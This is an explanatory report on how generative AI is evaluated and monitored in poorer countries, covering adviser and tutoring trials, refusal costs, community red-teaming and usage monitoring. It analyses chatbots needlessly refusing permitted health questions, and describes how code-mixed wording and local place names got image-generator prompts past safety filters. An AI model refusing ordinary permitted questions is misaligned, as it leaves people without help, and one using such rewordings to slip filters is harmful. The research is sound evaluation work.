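*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that access to an AI adviser had no detectable average effect on sales or profits. But the adviser made businesses that were weaker at the start do nearly 10% worse, while stronger ones may have done more than 15% better.

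Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice. Owners of weaker businesses more often acted on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which raised their costs or reduced their margins without bringing in enough customers. Owners of stronger businesses picked ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner, for example, started selling cold drinks to waiting customers. A test that graded only the advice would have shown almost no difference between the two groups.

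This fits Toyama's view that technology amplifies existing ability, but some owners who started with less apparently did worse with the adviser than they would have without it, rather than just benefiting less. A newer model that asked for a shop's accounts before suggesting a price cut might avoid the problem. Researchers are now testing AI advice elsewhere in East Africa. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial with entrepreneurs in Kampala, and Innovations for Poverty Action is working on a trial of a voice chatbot with 1,200 business owners in Tanzania.

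Asking users whether they like a service is cheaper than tracking their profits, but it can mislead. The International Growth Centre (2024) describes a non-AI business training program delivered by text message in Kenya, which owners continued to value even though it did little for their longer-run results. Some evaluations in rich countries also rely on users' opinions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered chatbots to 5,960 American adults and asked them immediately afterwards whether they felt prepared, were satisfied and would use the tool again. They answered before their medical appointments, so their answers could not show whether the appointments went better.

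### Tutoring in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

The clearest measured gains come from schools. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 test of an after-school English program at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Students worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot for up to twelve 90-minute sessions. Teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept the students on task.

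Students who won a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also did better on the school's ordinary English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had.

De Simone and colleagues equate the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That figure corresponds to the effect on the whole final test, 0.31 standard deviations, and the test also covered AI and digital skills. For English alone, the same conversion gives roughly 1.1 to 1.5 years. Even this sounds very large for six weeks, partly because the conversion assumes that students normally progress by only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year.

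There are other reasons for caution. Only 64% of the students offered the programme and 50% of the comparison group took the final test, although the effect remained positive under a method that accounts for the missing students. Leaving out the largest school halved the estimated overall effect, to 0.16. The World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025) reports that a World Bank team reproduced the calculations, but that does not fill gaps in the data. The comparison group received no extra lessons, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of the chatbot from that of up to 18 more hours of supervised English.

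A trial in Sierra Leone comes closer to separating them. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the trial, which took place in late 2025 and involved 1,763 students in 48 maths classes. Half the classes used Gemini, Google's chatbot, in some of their normal maths lessons, and the rest had maths as usual. Teachers in both groups received the same training. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote and ran the exams.

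Stronger students gained more in this trial, as they had in Nigeria. By the trial's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. Google and Fab AI think low motivation, poor reading and unfamiliarity with computers may hold weaker students back.

These results depended on teachers using the chatbot as a tutor. De Simone and colleagues cite research from Türkiye in which students who relied on a chatbot for answers could end up learning less. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, warns in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026* that general-purpose AI may improve students' work without teaching them anything. Heavy use of chatbots for homework in poorer countries is therefore weak evidence that students there are learning more.

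### Benefits from uses nobody designed

Most of these trials tested a service designed for a particular job. A team chose the users, wrote the instructions and often trained people to follow them. The results provide little evidence about what happens when a farmer finds an unexpected use for an ordinary chatbot, or when a student in Benin City uses Copilot at home without a teacher. The business adviser was the most open-ended service, but owners still had to use it for business.

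Researchers could instead give randomly chosen people an unrestricted chatbot, much as GiveDirectly plans to do in Rwanda, but no single measure, such as income, would capture every benefit. Agweyu and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem in their clinics, where a tool that helps with every illness may have only a small effect on any one of them. Researchers could first interview people to identify the uses, then run a trial of the most common or most valuable ones.

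### How the same refusal rate can cost more

Suppose 1,000 parents in a city and 1,000 in a remote village ask a chatbot about a child's cough, and it refuses to answer 10% of them in each place. In the city, 90 of the 100 parents without an answer see a nurse instead, so ten get no help. In the village, only ten of the 100 can reach a nurse, so 90 get no help. These numbers are invented, but the shortage of health workers is real. Agweyu and colleagues put the number of doctors in sub-Saharan Africa at about 0.3 per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in OECD countries.

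A test would record the same refusal rate in both places, even though nine times as many parents in the village went without help.

Refusing also protects people from bad advice. Suppose the chatbot would have answered 90% of the refused questions well and 10% badly, and that a nurse would have corrected any mistake. Among the parents with no nurse, refusal deprives nine people of good advice in the city and protects one from bad advice. In the village, it deprives 81 people of good advice and protects nine from bad advice. Both numbers are nine times as high in the village, but their ratio is the same, so in either place refusal is justified only if a bad answer does more than nine times as much harm as a good answer does good.

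The risk of harm may differ from one question to the next. A wrong drug dose for a baby could easily do serious harm, while advice to keep a coughing child away from smoke hardly could. A chatbot that declines to give a dose can still list the signs that a child urgently needs a clinic, which keeps much of the benefit.

Needless refusals were rare in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, but *IndicSafe* found them common in an old, small model. For people who use the best models, limits set by application builders may matter more. For example, if a teacher in a village without a clinic asked theTeacher.AI about a child's fever, it would probably decline to answer, even though the underlying model might answer well.

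Withholding a whole model has the same effect as refusing every request, except that people can usually use an older model instead. They then lose only the added benefit of the newer model, which may be small for a question about a cough but large for a language that the older model handles badly. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, even a large everyday benefit might not justify releasing it without safeguards. But with a filter that blocks only requests about weapons, the parents in the village would keep almost all of the benefit.

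## Can local people find the gaps before release?

A developer who wants a filter to block requests about weapons but not parents' questions has to know what parents ask. The developer can find out before release by paying local people to test a model or write questions for it. Qadri (2023) studied how image generators failed in South Asia and, in *Towards Globally Responsible Generative AI Benchmarks*, suggested collecting prompts with communities. Two larger projects have since tried this approach, one with students in Ghana, Nigeria and India, and the other with paid workers across India.

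### Students against image generators

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of programs that turn a written request into a picture. The team, most of whom work at Google, signed contracts with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and two Indian cities, Mangalore in Karnataka and Phagwara in Punjab. In India they avoided the largest cities and chose one site in the north and one in the south. In Ghana and Nigeria they picked universities where they already had contacts and avoided the capitals, though Kano is one of Nigeria's biggest cities.

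Each university could recruit up to 200 students, with up to 15 lecturers to supervise them, and aimed to produce 5,000 prompts in 12 weeks. Training began with online workshops on the kinds of harm a picture can do and how an innocent-looking request can lead to a harmful picture. The students then met on campus to try out ideas together. In Nigeria, a request in Pidgin produced a picture of a cat's eye, which some students considered harmful because they associated cats with witchcraft.

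During the test, a student typed a prompt and saw twelve pictures from a mix of seven models, with the models' names hidden. If a picture seemed harmful, the student selected it and recorded the type of harm, the trick that had produced it, the group it targeted, and what it showed. Lecturers checked the submissions, and the researchers met the lecturers every week. Once a month, the researchers sent out examples of fresh and overused ideas. For example, they liked a request for the house of a primary school teacher in Kano, and they discouraged more prompts that used red paint to stand in for blood.

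The students recorded 26,139 failures, each consisting of a prompt and a picture. One student asked for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery. The Ewe are a people of Ghana and its neighbours, but the model drew a white man operating on a sheep. Students in Punjab obtained sexual images by using the official names of Delhi's red-light districts. A tester who had never heard of those districts could not have tried those names.

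Many students mixed languages, which caused errors in the filters that screen prompts. One prompt about serving raw pork in a "masjid" passed as safe, but the same sentence with "mosque" did not. For Perspective, a widely used filter, 5.27% of the mixed prompts passed although their English versions failed, and another 4.97% failed although their English versions passed. Mixing languages therefore made the filter less reliable in both directions, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until it passes.

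### Who decided that a picture was harmful?

The student who submitted a picture judged it first, and a lecturer reviewed that judgement. The published method does not have several residents judge the same picture, so the results do not show how many people in Kano would object to the cat's eye.

The submission form listed four types of harm: sexual content, violence, stereotypes, and hate or harassment. Students could also choose "other" and explain why. An AI model grouped these explanations, then two of the researchers independently labelled the groups and settled their differences by discussion. The Nigerian students had explained only 0.3% of their submissions, so the researchers left Nigeria out of this analysis. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that the AI model may have missed themes that are unfamiliar in the West.

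The new categories included breaches of religious norms, such as a Sikh man smoking at the Golden Temple or visitors wearing sandals in a Hindu temple. Others concerned omens and taboos. Students in India objected to pictures of a broken mirror and of a monitor lizard inside a house, and students in Ghana objected to one of Ga fishermen fishing on a Tuesday. Some pictures showed things that are illegal locally, such as keeping a peacock as a pet in India.

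In many of these cases, the model drew what the student asked for, such as a lizard in a house. The student has little cause to complain, though the picture might upset someone else. A model that refused to draw omens would be little use to a Ghanaian novelist writing about them. In other cases, the model introduced the problem itself. A student in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect and got a child shaking hands, when the custom is to touch the elder's feet. Developers can correct that error, but Rastogi and colleagues leave open what a model should do about omens. The total of 26,139 includes both kinds of case, so not every one is a fault to fix.

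It is also hard to say how much the local setting contributed. The researchers compared their results with Adversarial Nibbler, an online contest that used the same form and drew an estimated 57% of its participants from North America. The two collections shared only 83 prompts, but this is weak evidence that the setting mattered, because people rarely type identical sentences. More of the contest's prompts referred to a particular culture (74%, compared with 58% of the students' prompts). The students' references covered a wider range, with more about food, ritual and social life and fewer about art.

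### Questions in eleven languages

Samiksha, a project by Microsoft, the Indian data-work platform Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), tests chatbots on everyday questions. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives the example of a woman who writes, in a mix of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe but doesn't want him jailed. The chatbot replies in English with a section of the domestic violence act. A better answer would give her the number of the women's helpline and explain that a court can, without jailing her husband, order him not to harm her.

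*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the health pilot that began the project in mid-2025. The researchers interviewed five civil-society organisations, four of which already ran chatbots, and drew up a list of eight health topics. Karya then paid 15 people to write questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One writer asked whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever. Another asked what to do when older women at home recommend breastfeeding straight after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it.

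The writers found it hard to think of questions from scratch, so the researchers gave them samples, but these influenced the questions they wrote. A sample about snake bites led several people to ask about rat bites, and a sample about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit led to a question about papaya.

The full version, which Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, in *Samiksha*, report, added law, finance and education and produced 23,785 questions in 11 languages. Language experts rejected questions that read like exam papers or copied the samples. Native speakers then judged answers from 14 models, giving each answer four scores from 1 to 3:

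- **Content and language:** two separate scores. An answer with no problems gets 3, one problem brings it down to 2, and two or more bring it down to 1.
- **Trust:** 3 if the reader would trust the answer completely, 2 if only after checking it, and 1 if the reader would want an expert's opinion.
- **Local knowledge:** 3 for a complete understanding of the reader's circumstances, 2 for a partial one, and 1 for none.

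The overall score is the average of the four scores. An answer that leaves out a detail (2), reads well (3), needs checking (2) and partly fits the reader's circumstances (2) would score 2.25 overall. In a separate exercise, people chose the better of two answers.

Some of the failures were local. Bengali is spoken in both India and Bangladesh, and models sometimes guessed the wrong country. One model recommended Bangladeshi payment services in reply to an Indian question about paying an electricity bill online. Another answered a question about paid training leave with Bangladeshi labour law. A chatbot could avoid both errors by asking where the user lives.

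The rankings were much less clear, and depended heavily on the method of scoring. GPT-5, the best-known model in the test, did very differently on each:

| Who judged and how | Top model | GPT-5's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring one answer at a time | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 14th of 14 |
| People choosing between two answers | Gemma-3-27B-Instruct | 2nd of 14 |
| AI models scoring one answer at a time | GPT-5 | 1st of 17 |

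People's own two verdicts conflicted with each other almost as much as people conflicted with AI judges, which is the conflict Bhat and colleagues emphasise. GPT-5 tended to give long answers full of jargon. Readers may have marked these down when working from a list of faults, yet still preferred them to thinner answers. The ranks also exaggerate the differences between the 14 models, whose average scores all lay between 2.43 and 2.68.

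Many of the answers had two human judges. The two sets of scores gave the same top three models but agreed less on the middle of the ranking. To find out why judges disagreed, the researchers studied a sample of 4,749 of these answers. Judges disagreed most about finance. For example, one trusted an answer in Malayalam about where to get a safe home loan, and the other did not.

Neither reader could necessarily tell whether the advice was correct. Workers in the pilot had struggled to judge facts, so the full version asked about trust instead. As a result, a fluent answer with a wrong drug dose could score well. Eleven specialists from civil-society organisations reviewed a small set of answers. The health specialists warned against suggesting yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because people who fear a diagnosis may choose the remedy and put off the visit.

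### A clinic chatbot in a power cut

Going PLACES and Samiksha mainly test what a model produces. Ireri and colleagues also want local people to help identify what could go wrong around the model, and they adapt four threat-modeling methods. Suppose a rural clinic plans to give its nurse a chatbot.

With reference class forecasting, the planners would look at what happened when similar clinics introduced earlier computer systems, then adjust for what is new about a chatbot. This needs little more than desk research, but it works badly if nobody recorded the earlier cases. With structured expert elicitation, they would ask specialists for probabilities and give more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. AI specialists could estimate how often the chatbot makes mistakes, and local health workers could estimate how often nobody would be there to catch them. In scenario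 planning, staff and residents would imagine several futures, such as a day without power during a measles outbreak, and check whether the clinic's plans would work in each.

System-theoretic process analysis treats an accident as a loss of control rather than the failure of a part. Analysts first name the accident they want to prevent, in this case a patient receiving a dangerous drug, and then map who or what controls the treatment. Suppose the nurse types symptoms into a tablet, and the chatbot suggests a drug and a dose. The clinic's computer supplies the patient's allergies, and a doctor in the city reviews risky suggestions over the internet and can overrule them.

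Now the power fails. The tablet still has its battery and a mobile signal, but the clinic's computer and its link to the doctor are down. The analysts go through the ways in which a control can become unsafe:

| Problem | What could happen in the clinic |
|---|---|
| A necessary action does not happen | The doctor never sees a risky suggestion |
| An action is unsafe in the circumstances | The chatbot suggests penicillin to a patient whose allergy is on the dead computer |
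| An action comes too late | The doctor's correction arrives after the patient has taken the drug |
| An action stops too soon | The signal drops after the dose appears but before the warning |

Next they ask why each might happen. The chatbot may treat an empty allergy field as a sign that the patient has no allergies, or the nurse may take the doctor's silence for approval. Both can happen without the chatbot or the tablet breaking down, and a benchmark that always supplied a complete patient record would miss both.

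The analysis suggests specific tests, such as removing the allergy record to see whether the chatbot asks about allergies, or cutting the connection halfway through an answer to see which part has already arrived. It also suggests a better design, in which the tablet displays "not reviewed" until the doctor approves a suggestion. Ireri and colleagues recommend fail-safe designs of this kind wherever human oversight is not guaranteed.

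An engineer in London who had heard about the power cuts could do much of this. But the nurse might know that the tablet's battery never lasts the morning, or that staff use ordinary ChatGPT on their own phones when the tablet dies. The map of the clinic's official system omits those phones. Ireri and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes a lot of work and depends on how well the analyst knows the system. They have proposed the four methods for African settings but have not tested them, and they warn that very local evaluations may arrive too late to affect a release.

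### What a small release can add

All these methods rely on what people can imagine or think to mention. In a staged release, a developer gives the product to a limited group, studies what they do with it, and expands only if the results are acceptable. The M-PESA pilot worked much like this, and it revealed that traders were using the service to keep their money safe overnight.

A small release can also show that people do not want the product. One organisation in the Samiksha pilot had built a chatbot for health workers, who preferred to ask a colleague or search Google. Scoring the chatbot's answers to more questions could not have revealed this.

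The same pilot provides some evidence that people write questions differently when they are asked to invent them than when they need an answer. The workers also translated questions from the records of a working chatbot, and these contained much less detail than the invented ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the real questions came from longer conversations and the coordinators had asked the writers to include context. But one organisation also told Hamna and colleagues that people usually leave out details when they first ask, like the Bangladeshi farmers who forgot to name their crop. Tests that use only carefully written questions may therefore make a chatbot look better than it is.

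Small releases reveal common habits but often miss rare harms. If a harm affects one user in a thousand, a pilot with 500 users has a 39% chance of including at least one case. Testing for the gravest dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, still has to happen before any release.

A pilot in California would mostly reveal how Californians use the product, while a pilot in Kano would expose people there to its first mistakes, possibly with less chance of compensation. The developer would owe people in Kano a clear explanation, somewhere to complain, and a way to stop the trial quickly. A company also can't stage a release once it has published the model's weights. And fraudsters have good reason to wait for the full launch, when they can hide among more users.

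### Who the testers are and what they earn

All the participants in Going PLACES were university students who received their instructions in English. The students in Phagwara are in the same state as Joginder Kaur, who marks her phone contacts with birds and hearts because she had no schooling, but they may know little more about her difficulties than an engineer at Google does. Of the 15 people who wrote questions for the Samiksha pilot, 14 had a university-level education and the oldest was 36.

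Neither project asked much about misuse. Going PLACES focused on innocent-looking requests for pictures, and Samiksha focused on ordinary questions. A market trader in Kano who had received fake payment notices could probably describe them in detail, but would have had no reason to do so in either project.

Going PLACES paid participants an average of $120 to $150 each for up to 12 weeks. With 524 identified participants, that comes to roughly $2.40 to $3 for each recorded failure, not counting staff and other costs. The work can also be distressing. The project paid for counselling in Punjab, and about 39% of the students there used it. Students at the other three universities received a list of mental-health resources.

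The Samiksha pilot paid 10 rupees, or about 12 US cents, for each question and 20 rupees for each judgement of an answer. Karya says its workers earn well above India's minimum wage, though the hourly rate depends on how quickly they work. The civil-society organisations were not paid for their interviews. Hamna and colleagues planned to pay them in later rounds, but those interviewed for the full version were not paid either.

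Test results also go out of date. The image generators in Going PLACES included Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which newer models have long since surpassed. Evaluators can run the same prompts on a new model, but published prompts may end up in its training data and inflate its score. Bhat and colleagues tested mostly open models, partly to prevent such leaks. *PARIKSHA*, an earlier evaluation of models for Indian languages, included a plan to repeat the work regularly.

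Repeating this community-led work everywhere would be a huge job. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports a discussion of this problem at a summit in New Delhi. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wanted evaluation to be continuous but asked how community-led work could extend to thousands of languages. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what a model can miss without such work. In some local languages, the expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot might not recognise that she needs help.

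### Would local tests predict later harm?

Some of these findings are useful without predicting how people will use the model. If a model answered a Bengali speaker in Kolkata with another country's labour law during a test, it could make the same mistake with other users. But the test does not show how many people will ask, or how many will lose pay because they believed the answer.

A stronger test of local knowledge would be a contest between a team in Kano and a team at the developer's headquarters. Before a model's release, each team would get the same budget and list the failures and misuses it expected in Kano. Several months later, investigators who had not seen either list would collect serious incidents there. If they found 20, of which the Kano team had predicted 12 and the headquarters team 11, the local team would have added little unless its 12 were very different from the other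 team's 11. If the headquarters team had predicted only four, the case for local testing would be much stronger. The investigators would also have to count the predictions that did not come true, because otherwise a team could win by listing everything it could think of.

Neither Going PLACES nor Samiksha reports a comparison of this kind. A fair comparison would be difficult because a developer that acted on a good warning might prevent the harm, making the warning look like a false alarm. Investigators could partly correct for this by counting blocked attempts as well as completed harms, or by testing the same requests on the pre-fix version of the model.

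## How can monitoring find new uses after release?

The investigators in such a contest would need a way to learn what people in Kano had done with the model. If they counted only the uses on the two lists, they would never find one that both teams had missed. The M-PESA team solved a smaller version of this problem by spotting odd patterns in payments and asking customers about them. But that team had about 500 customers, whereas ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and no company could hire enough people to read all their conversations.

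Anthropic has its own models do most of the reading. Its tool Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, groups conversations without predefined categories (Tamkin, McCain et al., *Clio*, 2024). This approach, bottom-up discovery, is also how researchers found out how much Pakistanis use ChatGPT to translate Urdu.

### From a conversation to a named group

Suppose Grace, a shopkeeper in Kisumu, asks Claude to write polite messages in Swahili to six customers who owe her money. Clio would handle her conversation like this:

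1. A small, cheap Claude model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details, so the answer might be "write payment reminders to a shop's customers", with no names or amounts.
2. Another program turns that answer into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Answers with similar meanings get nearby positions even if they share few words.
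3. An algorithm called k-means divides the map into as many groups as the analysts choose, often thousands. It places a centre for each group, assigns every conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats until little changes.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of answers from Grace's group, along with some from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a short description.
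5. The software drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Another model grades the remaining descriptions for privacy, and the software removes those that could identify someone.
6. Analysts browse what is left, on a map or in a tree of broad and narrow groups, and look into anything that surprises them.

Grace's conversation might end up in a group titled "Write debt reminders for small businesses", even though nobody had put debt reminders on a list.

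In 2024, running 100,000 conversations through Clio cost about $49, nearly all of it for the first step. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations in 15 languages, and it put 94% of them in the right broad category. Even in Georgian, its weakest language, it got about 93% right. But Claude wrote the test conversations, so they probably contained little slang that Claude would misread. Afrikaans was the only test language that originated in sub-Saharan Africa. The test also used 20 broad categories, so it didn't measure how well Clio picks out a small, unfamiliar use.

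### What Clio has found

Clio once grouped a large number of requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic but from many accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and the company banned the network.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check the filters that flag harmful conversations. For each group of conversations, they compared how often the filters flagged them with how worrying another model rated them. The filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged job applications, which are full of personal details, and conversations about Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy game whose players discuss how much damage a sword does. A safety team might have thought to test translations in advance, but probably not conversations about a fantasy game.

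In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about US politics. Most of the activity the company removed was ordinary campaign work, which its rules forbid. The same method could work before Kenya's 2027 election if someone applies it and understands Kenyan politics well enough to interpret the results.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on a pilot in which outside researchers could choose the questions. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo. They did this most often when they wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money.

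The outside teams saw only groups and percentages, so they could not check whether a badly worded question had misled the model. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat conversations are more often casual or creative than Claude conversations, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading groups when the teams applied them to Claude. Anthropic discarded all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording was at fault.

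Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how a model can mischaracterize users. If the model has to state every user's attitude to running, it may decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes exercise. Questions therefore need an option such as "nothing notable". The model's descriptions also tend to make uses sound worse than they are, so ordinary legal help can be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice". An analyst who saw that label on a group from a district without lawyers could easily mistake a beneficial use for a harmful one.

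Donated conversations from Nigeria or Pakistan would probably be a better trial set than WildChat for questions about those countries, if the donors agreed. A speaker of Hausa or Urdu could compare each summary with the original conversation and see what the model had misunderstood.

### Why a fixed list is still useful

Bottom-up groups are a poor way to measure change. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different groups, because small differences in the wording of the summaries can split one topic into several. If the group for debt reminders had 600 conversations in March and 400 in June, the analysts could not tell whether fewer people had asked for reminders or the software had grouped the conversations differently. The software also puts each conversation into only one group, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics.

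A fixed taxonomy applies the same categories to every batch of conversations. OpenAI has published figures on this basis for July 2024 to September 2026, so a reader can follow the share of messages about a topic such as writing for more than two years. The weakness, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out, is that a list made for a global product works better for the uses its designers expected than for others.

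The two methods work best in turn. After Clio finds debt reminders, analysts can write a yes-or-no question about them and apply it every month, as well as to any older conversations the company still holds. Anthropic similarly advises its research partners to use fixed categories to measure how common something is and open-ended groups to learn what each category contains. The analysts would need to repeat the bottom-up search from time to time, because the longer list will also go out of date.

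### Ten conversations in a million

A use can be common in one country and still almost disappear from a worldwide sample. Suppose a country supplies 0.2% of a chatbot's conversations, and in 0.5% of those people ask whether a message from a mobile-money service is genuine. The number of examples depends heavily on how the analysts draw their sample:

| | Random worldwide sample | Sample from that country |
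|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Conversations from that country | About 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Questions about mobile-money messages from that country | About 10 | About 500 |
| Cost at Clio's 2024 prices | About $490 | About $49 |

The country sample yields 50 times as many examples at a tenth of the cost. To expect 500 examples from a worldwide sample, the analysts would need 50 million conversations, which would cost about $24,000.

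If the ten conversations formed their own group, the minimum group size would probably exclude it. More likely, k-means would add them to a bigger group, because it assigns every conversation to the nearest centre. That group's title would then describe the majority, perhaps as "Check whether an email is a scam", and nobody would see that ten people had asked about mobile money.

The shares in this example are realistic. In a random sample of one million Claude conversations from August 2025, Anthropic found that 21.6% came from the United States and 0.7%, or about 7,000, came from Nigeria. The sample had no conversations from 25 countries and territories, including Samoa and Tonga.

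Even India can supply too few conversations for monitoring to detect a local use. It accounted for 5.8% of the roughly one million conversations behind Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026), more than any country except the United States. A use that was unique to India and made up 0.5% of its conversations would have appeared about 290 times, which is below the minimum of 500 that Anthropic applied to groups of requests from the same sample.

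The timing of a sample also affects which uses monitoring finds. Anthropic's earlier reports each relied on a single week of conversations, but by June 2026 the company was sampling every day. The daily samples showed that questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from one week in November could miss a similar rush of questions about planting, school exams or a religious festival.

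Analysts who add a large sample from a small country to a worldwide sample need to weight each country by its actual share of use. Otherwise, those 100,000 conversations would greatly exaggerate the country's share of the total.

### When privacy rules hide small groups

Minimum group sizes help protect people's privacy. If five people in a small town ask a chatbot about HIV treatment, a published description of their group could expose them to their neighbours. In a check of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the originals contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions.

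But the same rules can hide local uses even in a well-designed country sample. With a minimum of 500 conversations, a use expected to appear 500 times would fall short by chance about half the time. Anthropic's rule for that report also required 250 different accounts, and a family that shares an account counts only once. Clio's definition of private information also covers facts that could identify a village of 100 people. This protects the villagers, but it means Clio should never describe a practice that exists only in their village.

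Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of the 2026 pilot. They identified nobody but linked one group to a popular piece of open-source software. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users "substantially" in future studies. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that even several layers of such protection are insufficient without a formal privacy guarantee.

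Anthropic switches off the minimums when it uses Clio to investigate threats to safety, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. The company can therefore probably find small-scale misuse, such as a fraud run by ten people, more easily than small-scale benefits or failures that don't break its rules, such as bad advice about a cough given to ten parents.

To reach the minimum group size without lowering it, analysts could collect conversations for several months or combine neighbouring countries that share a language and a way of paying, such as Kenya and Tanzania. A company could also send local researchers a question instead of data. Asking them to find out what shopkeepers do with payment messages reveals nothing about any user, yet it may be enough to start an inquiry.

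### Whom a national average describes

Daniel Björkegren, who helped study the teachers' chatbot in Sierra Leone, points out in an article for the Center for Global Development that a large sample from a poor country may still contain few poor people. He argues that early adopters in low-income countries are wealthier people, who may do office work and speak an international language. This could explain some puzzling results. For example, Claude users in countries where few people have adopted AI are more likely than others to ask for help with programming. Claude also completes requests more successfully in countries where people have less schooling on average.

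Björkegren proposes that AI companies break down their figures by device, language and remoteness. None of these is an exact measure of poverty, but the companies already collect data on all of them. The last column of this table adds some likely sources of error:

| Breakdown | What a company could report | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Use on cheap and expensive handsets, and by voice or text message | Several people may share one handset |
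| Language | Requests in each language, compared with people's first languages, and how often users give up | A user may stop because the answer was good, or because the airtime ran out |
| Remoteness | Use in cities and in rural areas | A phone network may route a village's traffic through a city |

The error in the last row could be large. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* says the company infers the user's country from their IP address. An IP address usually identifies the right country, but it can be unreliable for identifying which district a mobile phone is in.

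The breakdown by device could still reveal uses that the national average hides. Suppose 90% of a country's conversations come from computers and expensive phones, and 1% of those are about farming. The other 10% come from cheap phones, and 30% of those are about farming. Farming would look like a minor use nationally, at 3.9% of conversations, but the breakdown would show that it is a leading use among people with cheap phones. However, if a worldwide sample included only 2,000 conversations from that country, 200 would come from cheap phones, and about 60 of those would be about farming. So this proposal, too, depends on larger samples from small countries.

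Björkegren also wants new categories of use, because the existing ones fit office work better than the lives of poor people. He suggests more detail on farming, health, business advice and dealing with officials. He expects poor people to use AI more than wealthy people do for homework, less for writing, and hardly at all for software. He also expects them to ask some questions about bureaucracy and social problems. AI companies could test these predictions fairly easily among users of the companies' own apps.

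New uses would be much harder to find among people who reach a model through somebody else's product. Anthropic's API data has no breakdown by country. Björkegren thinks local health or education apps may serve some of the poorest people better than AI companies' own chatbots. If so, the existing country reports leave out some of the people he most wants to know about.

### What happens outside the records

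AfriGPT is one of these services. The model's provider can count requests from Africell, but it cannot directly see the farmer in Sierra Leone who sent the text. A rule that requires 250 accounts would also count the whole service as one account. Only Africell can supply the missing figures, as it has begun to do for the researchers in Oxford. Providers could ask the larger application builders for simple counts by country and subject, though a small clinic or charity might struggle to produce them.

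Data donation lets researchers get data without going through the companies. This matters because the companies choose what to publish. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says there is no independent source to confirm the companies' reports. Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations.

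Donation studies began in Europe and the United States. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella extended the method to four more countries, none of them among the world's poorest. Participants had to know how to export their ChatGPT history, and the study did not include people who use AI mainly through WhatsApp or a search engine. Other donation studies could require less skill. For example, AfriGPT's customers receive their answers as ordinary text messages, so a fieldworker could ask permission to copy the ones still on the phone. The copied messages could show whether the parent who received advice about honey later mentioned a baby, which the researchers cannot see in anonymous records.

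Messages don't show what people did next, such as whether a parent followed the advice about a cough, so researchers have to follow up and ask. Anthropic did this in a survey about work, linking answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions. But the survey covered only people with at least five sessions, and just 12% of them were women, so it could hardly represent rural households where a woman borrows her husband's phone.

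Surveys that do not start from a company's users can reach more people, but whom they reach depends on how interviewers find respondents. The survey that found almost universal AI use in Kenya, for example, reached only people who were online. A phone survey would include owners of basic handsets, and a door-to-door survey could also include people who own no phone. Door-to-door surveys are the most expensive, and interviewers still have to describe AI in a way that people recognise, because someone who texts "the friendly AI" on a billboard may never have heard of ChatGPT.

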